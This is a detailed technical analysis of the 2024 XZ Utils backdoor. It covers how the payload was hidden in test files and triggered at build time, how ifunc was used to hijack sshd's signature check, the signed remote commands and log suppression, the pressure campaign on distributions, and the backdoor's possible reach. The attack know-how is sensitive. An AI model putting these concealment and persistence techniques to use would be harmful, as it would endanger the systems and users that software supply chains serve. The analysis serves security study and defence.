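The Linux kernel has its own small xz decompressor, taken from a sister project called XZ Embedded. On 20 March 2024, Collin (2024), in *[PATCH 01/11] MAINTAINERS*, explained that he had looked after this code since 2010 but had forgotten to add himself to the kernel's list of maintainers. He proposed an entry with both his name and Tan's, covering the decompressor, its documentation and a compression script. The entry's home page was on the subdomain that Tan controlled, and the patch listed Tan as its reviewer.

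The listing would have given weight to Tan's opinion on later xz patches, because developers consult the list to find out whom to ask about a piece of code. It would not have let Tan change the kernel directly. Even Collin had to send his patches to other kernel developers, and Andrew Morton accepted this series. Cox thinks the role would have been useful leverage for Tan, who may have prompted the proposal, and sees no indication that Collin was acting in bad faith.

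The entry was one of eleven patches that Collin, in *[PATCH 00/11] xz*, had submitted together, mostly to update the licence, the filters and the compression options. By 29 March the series had been in linux-next, where developers test changes intended for a coming kernel version, for a few days. That day the kernel developer Kees Cook asked Morton not to take any code from Tan, Collin or others associated with the project until the backdoor was fully understood, and Morton removed the series. Collin, who was on holiday, replied the next day that none of the patches was urgent. He has since said that XZ Embedded never contained anything malicious or suspicious. In July 2024 Collin, in *[PATCH v2 01/16] MAINTAINERS*, resubmitted the entry and listed only himself. The reviewer was Sam James of Gentoo.

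## How code in a compression library came to run in the login server

The two test files and the altered macro file did nothing until a packager built XZ Utils. The resulting library then took effect on a user's machine each time sshd started. Freund described most of this chain in his first report, although he warned that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) then went through the build stage line by line. Reverse engineers analyzed the machine code that ran inside sshd to work out what it did.

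### The data in the test files

One of the two test files, supposedly corrupt, held a short script. The other, supposedly a large valid file, held a much longer script and an object file of about 88 kilobytes. An object file is machine code that a build joins to other pieces to make a program or library.

Binary test files did not raise the questions that an undisguised object file in the repository would have, because the folder had held many of them since long before Tan arrived. Its README already explained that people had made many of the files by hand with a hex editor, a tool for changing individual bytes, and that no better source code existed for those files, so a reviewer had none to ask Tan for.

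The corrupt file matched its description in the README, which said it had three compressed streams and only the middle one was damaged. The attacker had damaged it by swapping a few byte values, and swapping them back restored the short script. The other file held the hidden material in two-kilobyte pieces, each preceded by a kilobyte of filler. A simple substitution cipher disguised the longer script, and a stronger cipher, similar to the old encryption method RC4, disguised the object file.

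Cox assigns 31,233 of the 33,707 bytes recovered in version 5.6.1 to the longer script, but he seems to have misread the step that extracts it. That step takes everything from byte 31,233 onward, rather than taking 31,233 bytes. The compressed script therefore took up only the last 2,475 bytes, and the object file took up nearly all the rest.

None of this ran with anyone's permissions yet. The project's tests might decompress the files, but decompression only turns one set of data into another. Collin's review notes for Tukaani trace the preparations back to a commit in January 2024. That commit was also easy to accept because it closely resembled the existing code for ARM64 processors just below it.

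### The macro file that started the script

The genuine build-to-host.m4 is a small support file from the GNU project. Tan's copy had a higher version number, a copyright line extended to 2024 and some extra lines in the dense style usual for such files. Cox thinks the changes would have looked fairly plausible to anyone comparing the two copies.

The extra lines found the corrupt test file without naming it, by searching the source folder for a pattern of hash signs and letters that only that file contained. They also avoided naming the program needed to decompress it, xz, by taking the program's name from the end of the file's name. One instruction appeared to deal with line endings but only copied its input. Together, the lines reversed the byte swap, decompressed the result and ran it as a script.

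The hidden script ran while the packager was running configure. Packagers routinely run configure scripts, which normally start other programs and write files. The hidden script had the permissions of the account building the package, so it could read and change whatever that account could. It didn't need a security flaw to get those permissions, because the packager had started it by running configure.

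Tan also added the macro file's name to the list of files that Git ignores. Lins and colleagues consider this step essential to keeping the malicious file out of the repository. In his notes, Collin calls the change correct, because the build tools generate this file and several others, and a project would normally ignore it. Both accounts can be right, since an honest maintainer would have made the same change.

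### Checks before the build went further

The short script unpacked the longer one, which first checked the build environment. It stopped quietly unless the build was for Linux on x86-64, the usual processor type in PCs and servers. The build also had to use the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, have a shared library with ifunc switched on, and be for a Debian or RPM package. Freund thinks the package condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Someone who compiled the same tarball by hand would normally have got a clean library.

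The script also checked for specific lines in certain source files. Collin had renamed one of them on 11 January 2024 while tidying the code. Cox infers that the attacker had been working on the backdoor well before then and that the renaming accidentally broke it. By the time 5.6.0 came out, the script used the new name.

All these checks ran on the packager's machine with the build account's permissions. They were unlikely to attract attention because configure normally runs checks like these and the hidden script discarded its own error messages.

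### A malicious object inside liblzma

If the checks succeeded, the script edited the Makefile, a generated file of instructions for compiling the library. It placed each addition among similar-looking lines. When the build later reached liblzma, the added instructions ran the same script again, and this time it extracted the object file.

The malicious object file had the same name as a genuine one, except for a hyphen in place of an underscore. The genuine file contained the code for CRC64, a checksum that XZ Utils uses to detect damaged data. The script sent an edited copy of the CRC64 source to the compiler without saving it to disk, and had the compiler record the original file's name for debugging. It then merged the malicious object into the result and deleted its temporary files.

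The build continued and produced a liblzma that still compressed and decompressed files. This stage also used only the build account's permissions, but the library would later run on other machines.

### From sshd through libsystemd to liblzma

The patched sshd loaded liblzma only because libsystemd depended on it. A commenter called bluca explained in the discussion under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that libsystemd needed the compression libraries to read compressed journal files, which hold a system's logs. The login server never reads those files, so it loaded liblzma at every start without needing it.

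On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Programs would then load liblzma only if they needed it, so sshd would not have loaded it. According to Cox's timeline, this would apparently have defeated the attack. Cox also mentions a suggestion by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the coming change made the attacker hurry. Tan had published 5.6.0 five days before the proposal, which counts against that idea, but systemd's developers had already discussed such a change in late January.

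When a program starts, the dynamic linker finds and loads the libraries the program needs, along with any that those libraries need, and connects the calls between them. It runs inside the program's process, so it has no account or permissions of its own. When a machine starts sshd with full administrative rights, the linker and any library code it runs have those rights too. The linker worked normally here, since a program that loads libsystemd must also load the libraries libsystemd depends on.

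### How ifunc let the backdoor run early

Most of a library's code runs only when a program calls it, and sshd never called liblzma. The attacker therefore needed code that would run without a call from sshd, and used ifunc to get it. Ifunc lets a library supply several versions of a function, along with a small piece of code called a resolver, which the dynamic linker runs to choose among them.

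An ifunc resolver is ordinary code that can do anything its process is allowed to do. In April 2024, Zack Weinberg suggested on the mailing list of glibc, the C library most Linux systems use, that the project reconsider ifunc altogether. He objected that it let application code run deep inside the dynamic linker, when the only legitimate use he knew of was choosing a version of a function to suit the processor. Sam James of Gentoo replied that ifunc was very difficult to use safely and gave an example of a developer misusing it without malicious intent.

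For each library function a program uses, the linker writes the function's address into a table. On these systems, sshd has the linker fill in the table at startup and then make it read-only, so that a later memory error cannot redirect the calls. This security measure also helped the attacker, because it forces the resolvers to run at startup, while code inside the process can still change the table. The hidden build script added the same setting to liblzma if it was missing.

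The edited CRC64 source called a function whose name suggested that it checked the processor's features, a normal task for a resolver. Freund found that the function ran twice as sshd started. The first call only increased a counter and returned the usual result, and the second started the backdoor.

The backdoor first checked that it was running in a program at sshd's usual location, with no sign of a terminal or of certain debugging settings. A server started by systemd has no terminal, but one started by typing a command usually does. When Freund first tried starting sshd outside systemd, the slow logins he was investigating did not appear. The object also contained no readable text to give it away, because it recognised the names it needed through a coded table. Setting a particular environment variable with a meaningless name before sshd started switched the backdoor off.

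The backdoor then had to wait for the linker to fill in sshd's own table, so it registered itself through an auditing feature that lets other code monitor the linker. When the linker reached the entry for the function RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor put the address of its own function there and removed its registration. The linker later made the table read-only as usual, which also protected the attacker's entry from accidental changes.

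By this point, code from a compression library was changing the login server from inside the server's own process. The code had that process's full administrative rights because the linker had run the library's resolver there.

### Whether the Hans Jansen patches were innocent

The two patches sent under the name Hans Jansen on 22 June 2023 used ifunc to choose a fast checksum function at startup. The stated benefit was a small gain in speed. The code worked as intended, and a reviewer could have read all of it without finding anything malicious.

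Developers disagreed afterwards about whether ifunc belonged in XZ Utils. On a Fedora mailing list, Richard Jones (2024) wrote that it looked suspicious in hindsight but was not generally suspicious in software that needs fast code for different processors. Another view in the discussion was that ifunc would make sense in video software but seemed to be in XZ Utils only to let the payload in. Weinberg's description of the legitimate use supports Jones's view, since it covers choosing a checksum function to suit the processor.

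The case against Jansen comes mainly from the account's history. Przymus and Durieux found that the account was created after 2021, had little activity and contributed nothing after the discovery. They conclude that it is unclear whether the patches were a genuine improvement or part of the attack. Cox adds that the name appears nowhere else on the internet, and that Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Jansen was probably part of the operation, because it would be quite a coincidence for the same little-known person to supply the feature the backdoor needed and then promote the backdoored release. The patches themselves don't prove it, and neither does the later inactivity, since an occasional contributor might well disappear after a scandal.

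It is also unclear how much the attack depended on ifunc. This payload needed it, since its build script stopped if the feature was missing. In *Building a backdoored Kernel*, the LWN commenter nix (2024) argued that the attacker would have found another method without ifunc, because an attacker whose code runs inside sshd that early has already won. That is probably true of a determined attacker in general, but any replacement would have needed another way to run in a program that never used the library.

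Collin removed ifunc in version 5.6.2. The release notes, as reproduced by openSUSE, stress that this was not for security reasons, even though the backdoor had relied on that code. Przymus and Durieux say he removed it to reduce complicated maintenance.

### The redirected signature check

Despite its name, RSA_public_decrypt checks digital signatures. sshd calls this function from its encryption library when someone tries to log in with an RSA cryptographic key. After the backdoor changed the table, these calls went to the attacker's function first.

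In an early analysis, which Alexander Patrakov reposted to Openwall's security mailing list, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explained how a stranger could use the backdoor. Someone connecting to an SSH server can present a certificate, which includes the signer's public key. The server checks the signature while it reads the certificate, before it has let anyone in. An RSA public key consists mainly of one very large number, which the person connecting can choose. That number normally looks random, so an attacker could hide an encrypted message in it.

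The hostile function tried to decode the number as a message. If that failed, it passed the request to the genuine function. Ordinary users could therefore still log in with their own keys, though more slowly, and the server still refused anyone with the wrong key.

At this stage the code ran with sshd's permissions. To limit the damage from faults, sshd normally uses a process with few rights to handle most communication with clients that have not logged in, while a separate privileged process, called the monitor, handles sensitive decisions. This separation did not protect against code that was already inside sshd before the split. Kaspersky's later analysis, Securelist's *XZ backdoor: Hook analysis*, shows the backdoor working inside the monitor.

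### What the holder of the private key could do

Anyone with the attacker's private key could send a command to an affected server, and sshd would run it without a login. Valsorda stressed that this was remote code execution, not a way around the password check, but Securelist's more detailed analysis found that the backdoor offered both.

Each hidden message began with three numbers, which the backdoor combined to get a command type from 0 to 3. Type 2 ran a system command under whichever user and group the attacker chose, including the administrator. Types 0 and 1 allowed administrator logins even if the server's settings forbade them, and changed the functions that check keys or passwords so that the attacker could log in with any password or a fake key. Type 3 closed the session.

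The backdoor could also hide these visits by suppressing most of sshd's log messages and replacing the record of a successful login with one of a failed attempt. After handling a message, it swapped the key it had received for an empty one to keep the attacker's data out of the logs. An administrator reading the logs of a compromised server might have seen only a failed login, which is common on any server connected to the internet.

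### Why nobody else could use it or easily test for it

The backdoor accepted only messages signed with a particular Ed448 private key. Ed448 is a signature scheme in which a private key makes signatures and a public key checks them. The library contained only the public key, and working out the private key from it is infeasible, so even researchers who fully understood the backdoor's code could not send it a command it would accept.

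Securelist found that the backdoor hid its public key in 456 ordinary instructions scattered through its code, each representing one bit. Together they make 57 bytes, the length of an Ed448 public key. The backdoor also used the first 32 bytes of the rebuilt key to decrypt incoming messages, so anyone who extracted the key could read a captured message but could not create a valid new one.

Each signature also covered a fingerprint of the target server's own key, so a message signed for one server would not work on another. Valsorda called the backdoor "gated/unreplayable" in an early summary, which was slightly too strong. A researcher called amlweems found flaws in the design, as the grugq, who writes a security newsletter, pointed out. Someone who captured a message signed for a particular server could reuse it on that server, but would first have needed to catch the attacker using the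 backdoor there.

The same design made infected servers hard to find. A scanner can usually test for a flaw by sending data and checking the response, but this backdoor behaved normally unless the signature was valid. Valsorda concluded that a reliable network scanner was impossible unless the backdoor had a bug. Administrators instead had to check the software on each machine, and Freund's report included a script for doing so. Researchers studied the backdoor in action by replacing the public key in their own copies of the library with one whose private key they held.

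### What changed in version 5.6.1

The first version of the backdoor caused errors that Tan had to explain. From 4 March 2024, testers of Red Hat's distributions saw warnings from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, about the function that started the backdoor. Freund attributes the errors to wrong assumptions in the backdoor's code about the layout of a program's working memory.

Genuine ifunc bugs gave Tan some cover. Gentoo users had reported crashes in 5.6.0 on the day of its release, although their sshd did not load liblzma and their packages did not contain the backdoor. On 5 March, Tan committed two fixes that Cox considers real. On 8 March, he committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox describes as an effective misdirection. Tan made the real repair the next day by replacing the two test files. He said he had generated the originals from random data on his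 own machine, and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so he could reproduce them.

That explanation was plausible for test files, but Tan could hardly repeat it every time he needed to change the backdoor. The new build script therefore included a way to update the attack by adding one new test file. At two points, the script searched all the test files for a pair of markers, using a different pair each time. If a file contained both markers, the script would decode and run whatever lay between them. No file in 5.6.1 contained either pair, so this feature never ran anything.

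*XZ Utils Backdoor*, an analysis by the security company SentinelOne, compares the two versions and suggests that the attacker planned further backdoors. Cox's simpler explanation is that the attacker wanted to update the existing script without drawing attention to old files again. The feature would have served either purpose. It shows that the attacker expected to keep control of releases for some time, because each tarball still had to include the altered macro file for the feature to work.

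The other changes were smaller. The attacker removed function names from the object file, which made it harder to analyse, and changed the encoding of the hidden data. The short script now checked five times in a row that it was running on Linux. The longer script also checked for Linux, but missing spaces made that check useless.

### The disabled sandbox check

The stray full stop that disabled Landlock entered the repository between the two releases. XZ Utils used Landlock as a sandbox, which limits the damage if a malicious archive exploits a bug in the program. The build checked whether Landlock was available by trying to compile a tiny test program.

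The full stop at the start of a line in that test program prevented it from ever compiling, so the build carried on without the sandbox. A poster on the oss-security list noted on 30 March that this happened silently unless whoever built the package had explicitly requested the sandbox. Collin writes in his notes that he was expecting a change to that part of the file because he and Tan had discussed the need for a fix there. He repaired the line on the same day as the post.

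Loganaden Velvindron traced the line to a commit that Tan wrote on 26 February 2024. Cox dates the change to 28 February and lists Collin as the person who entered it. Collin may have done so without noticing the full stop. The change was in CMakeLists.txt, a file for CMake, the second build system that XZ Utils supports, though Cox places it in the configure script.

That location makes its purpose harder to explain. The backdoor entered through configure, so the package builds it targeted did not use the altered file. Landlock also protected only the xz command, while the attack on sshd used liblzma. Cox suspects that the change prepared for something other than the sshd attack, but nobody has found what that was. The stray full stop could also be a typing mistake, although Collin calls it sabotage and few people would now assume that Tan added it by accident.

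## How Linux distributions were asked to ship it, and how far it could have spread

Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor, on 24 February 2024. Tan had no rights in Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu, so each distribution had to package the release itself before the backdoor could reach its users' login servers. Over the next five weeks, Tan and several other accounts urged the distributions to do so.

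### Requests to Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu

According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Tan began emailing Richard Jones, who packages XZ Utils for Fedora, on 27 February. In a Hacker News discussion of Freund's warning, Jones wrote that Tan had spent several weeks trying to get the new version into Fedora because of its "great new features". Jones also told Fedora's developers that Tan had been very insistent.

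Fedora built 5.6.0, and testers soon reported the Valgrind errors that the backdoor caused. Jones and his colleagues told Tan and worked with him on a fix. In the meantime they rebuilt the package with ifunc switched off, which also disabled the backdoor, although they didn't know it was there. When 5.6.1 came out, they switched ifunc back on in Rawhide, Fedora's development version. Fedora 40 was already in its beta freeze, so it kept the 5.6.0 build without ifunc. Jones later called this luck, and thought Fedora would probably have missed the hidden code even after days of inspecting the tarball.

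Debian was quicker to adopt 5.6.0. The packager Sebastian Andrzej Siewior added it to unstable within two days of its release, and a corrected package moved to testing on 5 March. The known campaign at Debian was for 5.6.1, which fixed the backdoor's errors. On 17 March Hans Jansen, the name on the ifunc patches, submitted *Update to upstream 5.6.1* (2024), a proposed change to Debian's package. On 25 March he filed a bug report asking for the same update.

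A Hacker News commenter pointed out that Jansen had both asked for a new version and prepared the package himself, as a "non-maintainer upload" (Debian's term for an update by someone other than the package's usual maintainer). The commenter thought this was a clever way to supply the compromised tarball without anyone examining what had changed upstream.

Other accounts soon supported him. Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, names misoeater91 and krygorin4545, both with little earlier activity. krygorin4545 had created a cryptographic signing key only two days before joining the discussion. One supporter said the Valgrind messages were making tests fail and holding up work, and another claimed to have almost reported the same bug. The messages were much friendlier than the 2022 complaints, and one ended by thanking Hans. Boehs also writes that Jansen created his account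 on Debian's code-hosting site in the same week as the request. If "the request" means the bug report, the date is slightly wrong, because the account must have existed by 17 March.

The supporters were right that Valgrind printed warnings, and honest developers had seen them too. Bugs in the backdoor caused the warnings, so people had a good reason to want the next release, which also contained the backdoor.

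Siewior uploaded 5.6.1 to unstable on the evening of 27 March, and Debian's changelog records that this closed Jansen's request. The version had been out for 18 days. Siewior had uploaded 5.6.0 within two days of its release, so the request probably prompted the upload. The attacker gained very little from it, because Debian's Security Team went back to the 5.4.5 code about 17 hours later, by the changelog's timestamps. Debian's *News for package xz-utils* shows that 5.6.1 never reached testing.

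Ubuntu copies many of its packages from Debian unstable automatically. On 29 February the Ubuntu developer Adrien Nader filed *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental* (2024), because decompression had been 60 per cent faster in his tests. A colleague pointed out that Ubuntu had already copied the package. Nothing connects Nader with the attack. The release contained real improvements, and people who knew the software wanted them.

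Tan himself sent Ubuntu a request on 28 March, at 12:45 UTC, titled *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*. He said he was an upstream maintainer, described 5.6.1 as a bug-fix release and warned that the Valgrind messages could break other people's tests. Boehs notes that Ubuntu's beta freeze was only days away. About two hours after Tan's request, Debian's Security Team prepared a return to 5.4.5. By the next morning, Ubuntu had marked the request "Won't Fix", and Nader was asking why Debian had gone back to the older version.

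Requests like these are hard to tell from ordinary ones. In the same month, a 1Password employee asked the author of a small compression library to upgrade to 5.6.1. Boehs looked into the request and concluded that its timing was just unfortunate.

### Whether systemd hurried the attacker

On 29 February, a developer proposed the systemd change that would have kept liblzma out of sshd. The aim was to shrink the small file systems that Linux uses while starting up, not to improve security. In a reply to Freund's warning, the security developer Solar Designer shared Kevin Beaumont's suspicion that the change had hurried the attackers.

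The timing only weakly supports this. Tan started writing to Jones two days before the proposal, although he could have noticed the earlier discussion in January. He also had a more ordinary reason to publish 5.6.1 on 9 March, since testers were asking about the Valgrind errors.

A commenter at LWN noted that the code systemd merged on 5 March was not yet in a release. Ubuntu 24.04 and Fedora 40 were both due in April and were already freezing their contents, so the change was unlikely to protect their first users. If Tan wanted to get the backdoor into those versions, the freezes were a more immediate deadline than the systemd change. The freezes also explain the late requests better than that change does, particularly the request to Ubuntu.

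It is also uncertain how long the change would have kept a determined attacker out. Solar Designer quoted Lennart Poettering, a systemd developer, who said that liblzma could also be loaded into sshd through libselinux, a library for another Linux security system. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found no such connection. He added that one of the routes Poettering described would have loaded liblzma too late for this backdoor, though an attacker could have designed a different backdoor.

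### What carried the release

Many systems distributed the compromised release, but the backdoor could work on only some of them. The table combines the distributions' records and notices with three wider lists: CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor* and an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council. Where a notice leaves it unclear whether the backdoor worked, the last column gives an inference from the build conditions and the sshd link described earlier.

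| System | What it carried | Could the backdoor work in sshd? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0 from 26 February, 5.6.1 from 27 March | Yes |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 from 5 March | Yes |
| Ubuntu 24.04, in development | 5.6.0 | Probably, as it used Debian's package and a patched sshd |
| Kali Linux | A compromised package, 26 to 29 March | Probably, as it is based on Debian |
| Fedora Rawhide | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | Yes, except in builds without ifunc |
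| Fedora 40 pre-releases | 5.6.0 | Disputed for early builds, no for the later one |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | A compromised package | Possibly, and SUSE published instructions for downgrading |
| Arch Linux and NixOS unstable | Both versions | No |
| Gentoo | 5.6.0 | No |
| Alpine edge | A compromised package | No, as it uses neither Debian nor RPM packages |
| Homebrew and pkgsrc | Both versions in Homebrew, a compromised package in pkgsrc | No, as neither builds Debian or RPM packages |

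Several of these distributions are rolling releases, which deliver new versions continuously rather than in numbered editions. Their users had chosen early updates, so they received the files early. Arch users, for example, installed a liblzma built from the compromised release, but it did not contain the backdoor because Arch's packages did not meet its build conditions. Arch's sshd would not have loaded the library anyway.

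Red Hat's *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users* (2024) identified two affected library builds but said Fedora 40 did not appear to be affected by the actual exploit. Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024) told people to treat Fedora 40 installations from before 29 March as potentially compromised. A commenter there narrowed the risk to machines updated between about 2 and 6 March, which could have received the second build. Jones considered that build potentially vulnerable. The third build had ifunc switched off. Fedora Magazine's caution was therefore justified for a few early testers, but most people who installed the later beta were not at risk from this backdoor.

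No version of Red Hat's commercial system, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), contained the compromised release. No stable Debian version was known to be affected, according to the Debian security notice that Daniel Richard G. (2024) copied into Tan's Ubuntu request in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*. The notice also listed packages going back to 1 February, three weeks before Tan added the two test files, probably because nobody yet knew how far back the tampering went.

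The distributions also had to consider that their own build machines might have been compromised. Debian stopped building packages on 30 March to reinstall those machines from its stable version. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, delayed the 24.04 beta by a week and rebuilt all its packages because it could not rule out that the backdoor had affected others besides XZ Utils.

### The figure of nearly 30,000 packages

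*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on the XZ Utils libraries, and treats this as the damage one compromised maintainer could do. The number comes from *Unveiling the Critical Attack Path for Implanting Backdoors in Supply Chains*, a paper by Lins, Mayrhofer and Roland for a conference held in November 2025 (according to the reference list in *Not In My Git Yard*, 2026). All three also worked on the April 2024 study by Lins and colleagues, which treats persuading distributions to ship the backdoored version as part of the attack's deployment.

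According to Enyedi, the figure includes both direct and transitive dependencies. A package depends on liblzma directly if it lists the library as a requirement, and transitively if it requires something else that depends on liblzma, as Debian's sshd did through libsystemd. Including transitive dependencies quickly increases the count, because thousands of packages can depend on a low-level package through others.

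The count of packages that depend directly on liblzma is much smaller. The systemd developer bluca ran a one-line search on a Debian-type system and posted the result at LWN, which showed 352 entries. He argued that without libsystemd, an attacker who controlled liblzma would have found another route into important programs. This is reasonable, since even 350 direct users offer plenty of choice, but another route would have required more work and probably a different payload.

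Both numbers count packages, which are entries in a distribution's catalogue, not machines. One laptop may have two thousand packages installed while another machine has three hundred. All the programs on a machine that use the packaged liblzma normally share a single copy of it. A picture viewer that loads that copy adds one to the dependency count but gives the attacker no way in, because this backdoor acted only inside sshd.

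One Debian unstable user described such a case on Hacker News. He found the byte pattern of the malicious code in his laptop's liblzma, but he had stopped running sshd on that machine long before, so the attacker had nothing to connect to.

The reach of a backdoor in liblzma depends more on how widely the packages that use the library are installed than on how many there are. Essential packages are on practically every Debian machine, so one of them can spread a library further than thousands of rarely installed programs. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) scores open-source projects on several measures of risk. It gives XZ Utils the maximum, 1.0, for how far Debian's essential and high-priority packages depend on it, but only 0.21 for community popularity. The maintainers of XZ Utils could thus affect almost every Debian installation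 while few people were watching their work.

A single packager's decision can also affect more than one distribution. Siewior uploaded 5.6.0 to Debian unstable, it moved into testing after about a week, and Ubuntu copied it from Debian without anyone having to request it. Tan therefore needed only one Debian packager to accept a normal-looking release for it to reach both distributions.

### A rough calculation of exposed machines

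Three quantities give a better estimate than a dependency count:

exposed machines = N × u × c

Here N is the number of machines running a distribution, u is the share of them that installed a backdoored version before it was withdrawn, and c is the share of those on which the attacker could use the backdoor. The value of c depends on the processor type, whether the machine runs the patched sshd, how sshd starts, and whether the attacker can reach it over a network.

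Suppose, purely for illustration, that a distribution runs on 10 million machines and only 0.5 per cent of them (50,000, mostly testers' machines) install the compromised version. Suppose also that 80 per cent of these have the right type of processor, half of those run a suitable sshd, and the attacker can reach half of the machines that do. Then c is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the attacker could enter 10,000 machines.

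Suppose instead that the same version enters a stable release and 60 per cent of the machines install it before anyone notices. If c stays the same, the result is 10,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 1.2 million. Exposure is 120 times as large, even though the backdoor, the library and the number of dependent packages are the same.

In practice c would probably rise as well, because testers often use desktop machines or temporary installations, whereas stable releases run on many servers that administrators control through SSH. A serious estimate would require a separate calculation for each distribution and kind of machine, with the results added together.

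Even then, the result would include machines that were open to attack but might never have been broken into. The attacker had to sign each command for a particular server, and every use risked discovery. Someone trying to keep the backdoor secret might have used it on only a few valuable targets.

### What a stable release would have exposed

The most dramatic estimate came from Alex Stamos, a computer scientist, who said that an undetected backdoor would have been a master key to any of the hundreds of millions of computers that run SSH. This describes only the very worst case, because many of those computers use other processors or an sshd that isn't linked to liblzma, and many run older stable systems that would never have received version 5.6. Stamos's estimate corresponds to values of u and c close to 1 in the formula.

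In *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) repeat a similar phrase, "skeleton key", from someone else's account. In their own words, they write more cautiously that the attack could have affected many users' systems if the malicious versions had entered the stable branches of major distributions. They don't estimate how many, which seems wise because the number depends heavily on how long the backdoor stayed hidden.

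According to Fedora Magazine, Red Hat was about to use Fedora 40 as the starting point for CentOS Stream 10, which leads to RHEL 10. The article argues that if the backdoor had been discovered two or three months later, it would also have affected RHEL and several related systems, including AlmaLinux, Rocky Linux, Amazon Linux and Oracle Linux.

The backdoor would not have reached RHEL's ordinary customers that quickly. In an LWN comment on *How the XZ backdoor works*, pbonzini (2024) explained that RHEL rarely moves a package like xz to a newer upstream version within an existing release. He expected RHEL 10 to include 5.6.1 but no earlier edition to receive it. Red Hat released RHEL 10 in May 2025, so the backdoor would have had to stay hidden for over a year to reach those customers through a finished release. Fedora 40 had also kept 5.6.0 with ifunc disabled, which accidentally protected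 it, and someone would first have had to re-enable ifunc.

Ubuntu 24.04 was at more immediate risk. It is a long-term support release, which many organisations choose for servers, and it came out on 25 April 2024, four weeks after Tan's request. Its development version already had 5.6.0. Without Freund's discovery, new Ubuntu servers could have carried a working backdoor that spring. Servers on older releases would not have been exposed until their owners upgraded, which often takes years, so the number of affected servers would have started fairly low and kept growing.

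The actual exposure was much smaller. Vincent Danen of Red Hat told CRN's *Red Hat Exec* that developers had found and fixed the problem before it posed a significant risk to the wider Linux community. Red Hat had an interest in calming its customers, but the release records support his claim. Almost all the affected systems were development versions or rolling releases, and the compromised packages had been available for only about a month.

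### Copies still online in 2025

Withdrawing a package does not remove the copies people have already made. In August 2025, the firmware security company Binarly reported that at least 35 images on Docker Hub, including some of Debian's own, still contained the backdoor. Docker Hub is a public site for sharing images. An image is a ready-made file system from which people start containers, which are isolated environments for running software.

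Rudra, reporting for the Linux news site It's FOSS, called the findings concerning. Debian's developers declined to delete their images, which they regarded as historical records of old development builds, and said people should use current images on real systems.

The risk from any one of these images is low. Most containers run a single program and have no login server, so an attacker would need to find an unusual one that runs a suitable sshd and accepts outside connections. But people build new images on top of old ones, which can copy the library into an image whose name and date don't show that it is there. Binarly's count is a minimum for publicly downloadable images, and like the dependency figure, it doesn't measure how many machines were running them.

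## The step from permissions to effective authority

Collin had given Jia Tan permission to publish XZ Utils. By March 2024, whoever held the backdoor's private key could run commands on some Debian machines, though nobody had given Jia Tan permission to run commands on other people's servers. A graph can show how the permission led to this power. Its points are people, accounts and running programs, and an arrow from A to B means A can affect what B does.

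### Two rules for the arrows

- **The code rule.** If A can change code that B runs, A can cause whatever B may do.
- **The persuasion rule.** If B tends to act on A's requests, A can cause some of what B may do, with some probability.

Both rules can apply repeatedly. If B may change code that C runs, A's authority can extend to C as well.

The code rule has a formal counterpart in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025). The paper extends MulVal, a tool that derives possible attacks from a list of facts and if-then rules. Under one of the paper's rules, malicious software running under a user's account can run code as that user. Other rules trace the compromise from a machine to its build environment, then to the software built there, and then to the next machine.

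Rules like these can trace the XZ attack from the tarball onwards, once somebody has marked the tarball as malicious in the tool. To explain how a malicious tarball came to carry a trusted signature, the graph must include people. *SoK* (2024) includes them among the "principals" in its supply chain model, and Lins and colleagues begin their path of the XZ attack with a stage called "building trust", which the persuasion rule covers.

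### From an email to a server

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described permissions with a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning anyone or anything that can act, and a column for each object. The cell P[s, o] holds the rights that subject s has to object o, so a column is the access list for one object. A simplified matrix for early 2024 looks like this:

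| | XZ mailing list | XZ repository and releases | Debian's xz package | One Debian server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with email | Send | None | None | None |
| Jia Tan | Send | Change, publish | None | None |
| Lasse Collin | Send | Change, publish | None | None |
| Debian's packager | Send | None | Upload | None |
| The server's administrator | Send | None | None | Full control |
| sshd on that server | None | None | None | Full control |

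In October 2021, Tan had the same permissions as anyone else. He could email patches to the mailing list, where Collin read them and merged the good ones. By the persuasion rule, Tan could therefore cause changes to the repository, but only those that Collin would accept after reading them.

Strangers have a little authority of this kind in most open-source projects. Lins and colleagues point to a change from Tan's account that replaced a safe printing function with a less safe one in libarchive, a library for handling archive files. The libarchive developers merged it in November 2021. It is uncertain whether the change was related to the XZ attack.

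Collin could also grant permissions. Persuasion led him to give Tan commit access and later let him make releases, which added new entries to the access matrix. Tan could then change and publish XZ Utils without first persuading anyone.

Packagers usually take new upstream releases, often without being asked, so the persuasion rule applied again at Debian, with a high probability of success. The code rule applied when the packager's build ran the configure script from Tan's tarball. Tan's hidden script could do whatever the build account could, and it put a malicious object into liblzma. The packager then uploaded the result, which Tan had no right to do himself.

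Debian machines run what Debian's packagers upload, so Tan's authority extended to every machine that installed the update. On a suitable server, sshd loaded liblzma, and the dynamic linker ran the library's code inside the sshd process. Tan could then make sshd do anything it had permission to do, including run any command as any user.

Tan's cell in the server's column was still empty, so no access list had granted him this power.

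### Taking the links away

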